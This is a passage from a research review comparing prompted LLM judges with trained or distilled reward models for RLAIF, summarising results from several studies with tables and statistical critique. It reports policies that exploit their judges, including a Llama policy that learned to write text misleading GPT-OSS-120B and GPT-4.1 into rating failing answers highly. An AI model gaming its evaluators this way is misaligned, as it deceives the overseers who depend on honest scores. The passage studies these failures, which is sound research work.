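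A more accurate judge can train a worse policy even when both judges come from the same training run. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 trained a better policy than the version from step 300, though it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%). They suggest that reinforcement learning on verdicts rewards any reasoning that reaches the right label, including reasoning that fails on the policy's new stories. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it is plausible because Lai and colleagues found that judges often choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

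Larger judges kept helping even when they were bigger than the policy. For a 4B policy trained with answer-only judges, the five best checkpoints averaged 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. The gains were less regular with reasoning judges, where the 8B judge led to a slightly higher average than the 14B judge (1,488 against 1,437). Guo and colleagues also found that larger prompted judges trained better policies, while *QUBRIC* found almost no difference among three much stronger judges. In the reference-judge design, a larger judge may help partly because it imitates the 32B reference more closely.

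The algorithm's settings mattered even more than the choice of judge. In a separate set of runs, lowering $\beta$ in the DPO loss from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122. Most of the main runs used 0.02, so their policies were probably still some way from the best results possible with their judges.

### A second opinion on the stories

Raychev and colleagues also had a different model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, compare the policies' stories. They used the best checkpoint for each type of judge in the two settings with a 4B policy and a 4B or 14B judge, with 40 prompts from each setting. The model preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, 17 with the 4B judges and 25 with the 14B judges.

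The reference judge's ratings predict a much larger advantage. Leads of 135 and 269 points correspond to win rates of about 68% and 82%, or roughly 60 wins in 80 comparisons. The researchers chose the checkpoints for their high ratings, which probably inflates this prediction somewhat. Even so, 60 is well above the range consistent with the 42 observed wins, about 33 to 50. The second judge's results therefore leave open whether answer-only judges are better or worse.

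One possible cause is that the reference and the answer-only judges both give a verdict without reasoning. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned judge may fall back on its original model's preferences when a policy's stories become unfamiliar. The reference and the answer-only judges might then share preferences that have little to do with quality. The researchers propose comparing the reference with the original Qwen3-32B on early and late stories, but they haven't done so. The second judge can't resolve the question either, because it is another Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, and it judged each pair in only one order.

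The stories are another reason for caution. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories that the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect this repetition across prompts, though it would be obvious to a person who read ten of the stories.

### Reasoning judges trained on GPT-OSS-120B's labels

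The study of reasoning judges, which found that a larger judge only delays exploitation, used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as its reference judge. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores from 0 to 9 that it gave single answers. Judges without reasoning learned from the scores alone. Reasoning judges first imitated GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, then were trained by GRPO with a reward based on its labels. The researchers used each judge to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters by GRPO, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the policies at regular intervals.

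| Training judge | Policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, not fine-tuned | small improvement |
| Fine-tuned, no reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | rose, then fell sharply |
| Fine-tuned by GRPO only, with reasoning, 4B and 8B | rose, then fell sharply |
| Fine-tuned on the reference's reasoning, then GRPO, 4B and 8B | kept rising |

The policies eventually earned high rewards from whichever judge trained them, and most of those trained with fine-tuned judges came close to the maximum of 9. Only the reference judge's scores distinguished the runs. Rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for each prompt didn't stop policies from exploiting judges without reasoning. Neither did a KL penalty, at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that a KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping did.

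Agreement with the reference predicted these outcomes poorly. On the study's agreement scale, where 100 is perfect, the 4B judge trained by GRPO alone scored 85.1 and the one that had also imitated the reference's reasoning scored 85.9, yet the policies trained with them moved in opposite directions. Longer reasoning had a clearer effect. The researchers trained 8B judges on reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B had written at low, medium and high effort. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per answer, and their agreement scores were 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Policies exploited the low-effort judge most severely, and the high-effort judge did best.

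The researchers concluded that a small judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. The scores alone would have supported the same conclusion.

### A policy that fooled the reference

The researchers inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to write text that misled judges into giving high scores to answers that failed the user. GPT-OSS-120B consistently gave these answers high scores, even though the judging prompt already warned about manipulative answers. Several stronger versions of the warning didn't help.

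Other evaluators made the same mistake. Arena-Hard v2 used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and its judging task and prompts also differed from those in training. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, about the same as DeepSeek-R1. A second Llama policy, trained by GRPO with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the difficult prompts, close to the 86.8% scored by OpenAI's much larger o3. Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long, and the policy learned a similar way of misleading it.

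These results undermine the ranking in the table above. The judges that had copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning produced the policies with the highest scores, but the score no longer measured quality. One explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that the copies inherited the reference's weaknesses, so the reference also overrated text that exploited a copy. Exploits of the other judges didn't transfer to the reference, so its scores exposed them. The policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B also did not reach the Llama policy's level on Arena-Hard, so the starting model has some effect.

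The prompted Qwen3-4B judge is also hard to evaluate. Its policies improved only slightly according to the reference judge, which would normally count against it. But the larger gains from the fine-tuned reasoning judge came at least partly from deception, so the experiment can't show which judge's policies gave more useful answers. The researchers also don't report training a policy directly on GPT-OSS-120B's scores, which would have shown whether a policy would find the same weakness in the reference judge without being trained on a copy of it.

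The finding also matters for Zhang and colleagues' comparison of judging formats, where GPT-OSS-120B graded the policies too. A second evaluator helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, and GPT-4.1 may share them because it comes from the same company as GPT-OSS-120B.

### Training on the expert's own scores

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, included a run in which the reference judge itself supplied the reward, which neither of the two preceding studies did. Their reference judge, which they called the expert, was a strong Claude model standing in for a human specialist who doesn't have time to grade every answer. It wrote a critique of each answer and scored it from 0 to 100. In one version of the experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.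 In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments for AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

Each policy trained by GRPO, with the reward coming from one of three sources:

- The expert's own scores for every answer, which is direct RLAIF with a very strong judge.
- A prompted proxy, which was the policy's original model with the expert's grading prompt.
- A proxy updated from the expert's feedback during training, either by rewriting its prompt or by fine-tuning it.

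Ye and Benton measured success as the share of the expert-trained policy's improvement that another policy achieved:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_0}$$

Here $R$ is the expert's average score for the policy, $R_0$ is that score before training, and $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the score of the policy trained on the expert's rewards. That policy gained 39 points on stories and 18 on research plans.

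| Source of the reward | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's own scores | 100% by definition | 100% by definition |
| Prompted proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with a rewritten prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, small sample budget | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, large sample budget | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

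Ye and Benton had the expert score the policy every 50 to 100 steps and stopped training when the score began to fall, so the prompted proxy's results are the best it could achieve. On stories, the proxy's 8% is a gain of about three points. Haiku 4.5 did much better as its own judge, possibly because it is a stronger model, though the task also changed.

### Updating the proxy's prompt

To rewrite the proxy's prompt, Ye and Benton gave a strong model ten answers with the expert's and the proxy's assessments of each, and had it write a rubric meant to bring the proxy's scores closer to the expert's. For stories, they generated 20 rubrics and kept the three that made the proxy's scores correlate best with the expert's on other answers. The proxy used these rubrics for 50 training steps, after which they used 100 new grades from the expert to check whether the policy was still improving. If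 the policy had got worse, they generated new rubrics from its current answers.

This procedure used about 3,000 expert samples for stories, mostly to choose between rubrics and check the policy. Nearly all the gain came before the second rewrite. With later rubrics, the judge often gave almost every story a high score, so its scores no longer separated good stories from bad ones. For Haiku 4.5, new rubrics did no better than the original prompt (35% versus 39%). In these runs, new instructions didn't fix a judge that the policy had already learned to exploit.

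### A fine-tuned proxy that stays up to date

The proxy was fine-tuned to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including the critique and the score. Fine-tuning began with several thousand assessments of the starting policy's answers. Every few hundred steps, the expert assessed answers from the current policy, and the proxy trained on those assessments. The proxy is therefore a distilled reward model that writes text and is updated as the policy changes. With the large sample budget, training policies on its scores matched training them on the expert's scores for both tasks.

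The distilled reward model that lost to a live judge in Guo and colleagues' experiment was small, gave only a number and stayed frozen. Ye and Benton's proxy was as large as the policy, wrote out its reasons and received new labels. Comparing the studies can't show which difference mattered most, but two further tests on stories give some indication.

Ye and Benton first tested whether the proxy goes stale. They saved it after its initial training and after later updates, and used each version to train a new policy from the start. The versions agreed with the expert about equally well on early answers, but after several hundred steps the later versions agreed with it more. The second and third versions recovered the whole gap, while the first, which had seen only the starting policy's answers, did not. The later versions had also trained on more data, so their advantage doesn't come entirely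 from seeing more recent answers.

In the second test, the researchers replaced the written assessment with a scalar output that predicted only the expert's score. This model had the same amount of data and the same schedule of new labels as the large-budget proxy. Each update sharply improved its agreement with the expert, but the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps every time, so frequent updates were not enough to make it a good substitute for the expert. Proxies trained only on the written feedback, without the expert's scores, recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as proxies trained on the same amount of data with complete assessments. This suggests that the critiques provided most of the useful information. However, the scalar model lacked both the critiques and the chance to reason before scoring, so the test can't separate the effects of these two differences.

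Fine-tuning the Qwen3-8B proxy on few expert samples made it agree with the expert less than the original prompted model did. Agreement improved only with more samples and repeated passes over the data. A developer with only a few hundred expert assessments may therefore do better to put them in the judge's prompt.

All these percentages depend on using the expert as grader and on where Ye and Benton stopped the expert-trained run. They chose the stopping point by hand. Further training on the expert's live scores made the policy's answers collapse into repetitive patterns, even though the expert was a frontier model. The expert also graded the policy trained on its scores, which may have inflated that policy's gain. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and identical runs varied considerably, though the differences between the main methods were larger.

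## Tasks where the trained policy can be checked against known answers

In most of the experiments so far, people or language models graded the policies, so a policy could score higher by appealing to the grader's tastes. Only a few experiments have compared prompted judges with trained reward models on tasks that have a correct answer or a score that a program can compute. Several of these trained small game-playing networks, called agents, instead of language models.

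### A prompt against a handful of labelled examples

In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon, Xie and colleagues used GPT-3 as a live judge before Lee and colleagues introduced direct RLAIF. A user described a goal in a prompt, and an agent played a game. GPT-3 then read a text summary of the outcome and answered whether it met the goal, giving the agent a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". When the prompt contained examples, Kwon and colleagues also trained a small neural network on them as a reward model.

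They tested three kinds of game:

- In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the agent accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing. The user might want the agent to reject any offer below 30%. GPT-3 and the network got either ten labelled offers or just one.
- In matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, each combination of moves pays each player a fixed amount. GPT-3 got no examples, only the name of a goal such as equality or the greatest total welfare. There was nothing to train a network on, so the comparison was a prompt that named no goal.
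- In Deal or No Deal, the agent bargains over books, hats and balls. GPT-3 and the network got three labelled negotiations that illustrated a style, such as stubborn or competitive.

For each goal, Kwon and colleagues wrote a program that computed the true reward, and used it to check the training rewards and the agent's final behaviour. The table gives averages over the goals and three training runs.

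| Game | Comparison | Correct rewards, comparison | Correct rewards, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, comparison | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | trained network | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | prompt without a goal | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Deal or No Deal | trained network | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

GPT-3's lead in the Ultimatum Game came from the single-example condition. With ten examples, the two scorers did about equally well. The single example came with a short explanation, which the network couldn't take as input. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by 32 points on average, more than its lead in the table. In Deal or No Deal, the network needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3.

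The network learned from the user's examples, not from GPT-3's judgments, so the experiment doesn't test distillation. It shows that prompting a model with a few labeled examples works better than training a network on them from scratch. A developer could also have GPT-3 label hundreds of negotiations and train the network on those, but Kwon and colleagues did not try this.

Two results from Kwon and colleagues support the finding from summaries that a scorer's accuracy can be a poor guide to the policy it trains. One negotiating style, "versatile", required the agent never to repeat a proposal. The network classified 96% of negotiations as failing this test. About 70% of them did fail, so the network was about as accurate as GPT-3, but its agent learned much less. When Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2, the rewards were correct 24 percentage points more often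 than the network's, but the agents did slightly worse.

### Game rewards distilled from a language model

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, came closer to testing distillation. They trained agents on short web tasks (MiniWob-Hard), the word game Wordle, simulated robot control (MetaWorld) and NetHack, a dungeon game with very long episodes. In one condition, an open language model scored the agent's observations, and the scores were the reward. In the other, the language model chose which of two observations showed more progress, and a reward model learned from those choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. The agents never received the tasks' own rewards, and each result is an average of ten runs.

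Only the distilled reward worked in all four settings. The language model's written ratings did nearly as well on the web tasks but far worse on NetHack. Lee and colleagues found the opposite on summaries, where the live judge had the advantage. But Klissarov and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, also changed the judge's task from comparing to rating, so the gap on NetHack could reflect poor ratings by the language model more than any benefit of distillation.

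Klissarov and colleagues also saw a fixed reward model fail. In a NetHack experiment, they asked the language model to favour sequences of play without repetition, so that the agent would explore. Agents did well when the model supplied its preferences during training, but performance collapsed when it supplied them all beforehand. The researchers think the likely cause was the agent's frequently changing behaviour, which fits Guo and colleagues' staleness explanation for summaries.

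A second NetHack study, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), kept the judge's task the same across agents. Llama-3.1-8B labeled the game's text messages as helpful or unhelpful during play. One agent looked up each message in a table of these labels and got no reward from the language model for messages not yet in the table. Another agent got its reward from a classifier that was continually updated on the same stream of labels.

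While the agents took two billion steps, the language model could label only about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the steps. Across four tasks with five runs each, the classifier did modestly but consistently better than the table. When Zheng and colleagues discarded 99% of the labels, the table's agent got much worse, but the classifier's agent did about as well as before.

The classifier has an advantage because it can score messages the judge never labelled. In direct RLAIF, a live judge scores every answer, so the classifier loses this advantage unless the developer can't afford that many judge calls, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

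### Ethical judgments

*Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled and direct RLAIF on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios with a human-labelled right answer to each. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of the five approaches to ethics that the benchmark covers. The policy was Google's Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned on 3,000 labelled scenarios and then trained by PPO to write justifications. For the distilled route, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between pairs of justifications, and a 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned from its choices. For the direct route, a different judge, GPT-OSS, scored the policy's answers.

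The table gives the share of scenarios on which each policy's answer matched the human label.

| Approach | Original model | Supervised baseline | Distilled RLAIF | Direct RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Deontology (duties) | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
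| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

Both kinds of reward training undid almost all the gains from supervised fine-tuning. The supervised baseline's 96.9% on the utilitarian approach is probably inflated, because the position of the right answer in that part of the data is partly predictable. But it also beat both RLAIF policies on three of the other four approaches.

Neither route had a clear advantage. Distilled RLAIF was ahead on three approaches and direct RLAIF on two. (In the paper's text, direct RLAIF also leads on justice, but the table shows the reverse.) The largest gap, 2.5 points on justice, is a little under two standard errors for a test of 2,704 scenarios, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

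Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues blame reward hacking. They suggest that, because both scorers gave low scores even to good answers, the policies earned more reward by writing like the original model. Their other results make this unlikely. Reward hacking raises the reward that a policy earns, but the distilled policies' own reward models preferred the supervised baseline's answers on all five approaches, by as much as 85% to 15% on deontology. The reward models had also preferred the baseline's answers to the original model's in 69% to 83% of comparisons. Training therefore moved the policies towards answers that scored lower, which points to a failure of the PPO runs. Low scores for every answer shouldn't cause this, because PPO subtracts the expected reward before it updates the policy.

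Some of the reward models were also unsound. The researchers tested them on pairs where Gemini 1.5 Pro had written the preferred answer and Llama 2 the rejected one, so a reward model could score well just by recognising which model wrote each answer. On justice, the reward model preferred the rejected answer in 93.75% of pairs, but the researchers reversed the result and reported 93.75% accuracy because the rejected answers were more detailed.

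For these reasons the experiment can't confirm or contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that direct RLAIF beats distilled RLAIF, since comparing two rewards requires at least one policy that improves.

### Relevance in shopping search

*SHE* (Jiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a 42-billion-parameter model to judge whether a product matches a shopper's search on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The model reasons through five steps, from interpreting the search to grading the product. An appendix compares plain GRPO, which uses no reward model, with versions that add either a scalar or a generative reward model. The generative one has 13 billion parameters and learned from human judgments of reasoning steps, so it is a trained judge rather than a prompted one.

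The measure was macro F1. For each grade, precision $p$ is the share of the policy's uses of that grade that are correct, and recall $r$ is the share of products deserving the grade that receive it. F1 for the grade is $2pr/(p+r)$, and macro F1 is the plain average over the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. On about 13,000 samples, the results were:

| Reward | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
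| GRPO without a reward model | 77.04 |
| With a scalar reward model | 77.31 |
| With a generative reward model | 77.66 |

Jiao and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the gaps are too small to interpret without them. If two policies differ in correctness on a tenth of 13,000 items, the gap in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.28 points from the choice of test items alone, and macro F1 is usually noisier than accuracy. Differences between training runs would add more noise. The generative model's 0.35-point lead over the scalar one would be at least twice the typical difference between two identical runs only if the standard deviation between runs were 0.12 points or less.

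Elsewhere in the paper, Jiao and colleagues describe scores of 65.54 and 65.64 as closely matching. Replacing human labels with the reward model's verdicts on two of the reasoning steps lowered macro F1 by 0.27 to 0.43 points, about as much as switching from a generative to a scalar reward model. The appendix also omits the scalar model's size and training data. The order of the three results agrees with the offline comparisons on chat tests, in which the best fine-tuned generative models led the best scalar model by a few points at most. However, it is only weak further evidence for them.

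### A judge that gives almost every answer full marks

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a planner, a model that writes a plan for solving a problem. A second model with frozen weights, the executor, reads the plan and writes the program, and tests check whether the program works. The planner's reward is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}X + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,u$$

where $X$ is 1 if the program passes and 0 if not, and $s$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the plan. The uplift $u$ is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without one, each estimated from three attempts.

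In the main version, $s$ came from a reward model trained on 6,000 problems. Each problem had one good plan and several copies with planted errors, all rated by a language model that could see the correct solution. For comparison, Han and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to supply $s$ using the same scoring criteria. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that Qwen2.5-7B planners solved.

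| Planner's reward | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained planner) | 68.9 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Test results only | 70.1 | 61.6 | 59.0 | 32.8 | 52.3 |
| With the prompted judge | 67.1 | 62.2 | 58.8 | 31.8 | 51.5 |
| With the trained reward model | 72.6 | 64.0 | 61.2 | 36.0 | 54.9 |

Adding the prompted judge did no better than using the test results alone. Han and colleagues explain this by showing what happens when a judge gives every plan in a GRPO group the same score $c$. Let $q$ be the executor's probability of success with a plan and $q_0$ its probability without one. The expected reward is then

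$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(q - q_0) = \tfrac{1+c}{2}\,q - \tfrac{c}{2}\,q_0$$

All the plans in a group are for the same problem, so they share the same $q_0$. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the last term, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor $(1+c)/2$. Suppose four plans have success probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with $q_0 = 0.4$ and $c = 1$. Their expected rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These are the same advantages as if $q$ were the reward, so the judge adds nothing. The policy would learn nothing from such a group in direct RLAIF, where the judge's score is the whole reward.

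Han and colleagues derived this result but only partly measured it. Of the 600 judge scores they logged during training, 573 were exactly 1.0, and the mean was 0.990. They did not train a planner with $s$ fixed at a constant. They also did not report how often every plan in a group got the same score, which Zhang and colleagues did report for rubric judges. If scores were independent, about 31% of groups of eight would contain at least one plan scoring below 1.0. The 27 scores below 1.0 averaged about 0.78, so they could have changed the reward only slightly.

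The benchmark results fit the argument, since the planner trained with the judge solved 633 of 1,228 problems and the one trained on test results alone solved 642. But with a constant score of 1, the planner trained with the judge should have done slightly better, because its reward used four executor attempts per plan instead of one, which made it less noisy. The small deficit is probably due to chance.

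The trained reward model's lead over the judge is larger, at 41 problems or 3.3 points, but still uncertain. Han and colleagues describe their main results as averages over three runs, but every score in their main table for code equals a whole number of solved problems. That would be expected from single runs but rare for averages of three. Results also changed with settings that should matter little. For example, the planner's score fell by 1.7 points when the uplift was estimated from five attempts instead of three, even though more attempts make the estimate more precise.

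The result agrees with Raychev and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned judges train better policies than prompted ones of the same size. Here tests graded the programs, so the trained model's advantage can't come from sharing the grader's preferences, as it might have in their experiment. But the trained model learned from plans rated by a model that had seen the correct solutions, which the prompted judge had not seen.

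In the checklist study, a 72-billion-parameter judge also gave full marks to nearly everything, which explained why training on a single rating from it produced poor policies. Lee and colleagues' live judge was less exposed to this problem because its reward was an average over all possible ratings. Han and colleagues used only the judge's written score, so a prompted judge might have done better in their experiment with Lee and colleagues' scoring method.
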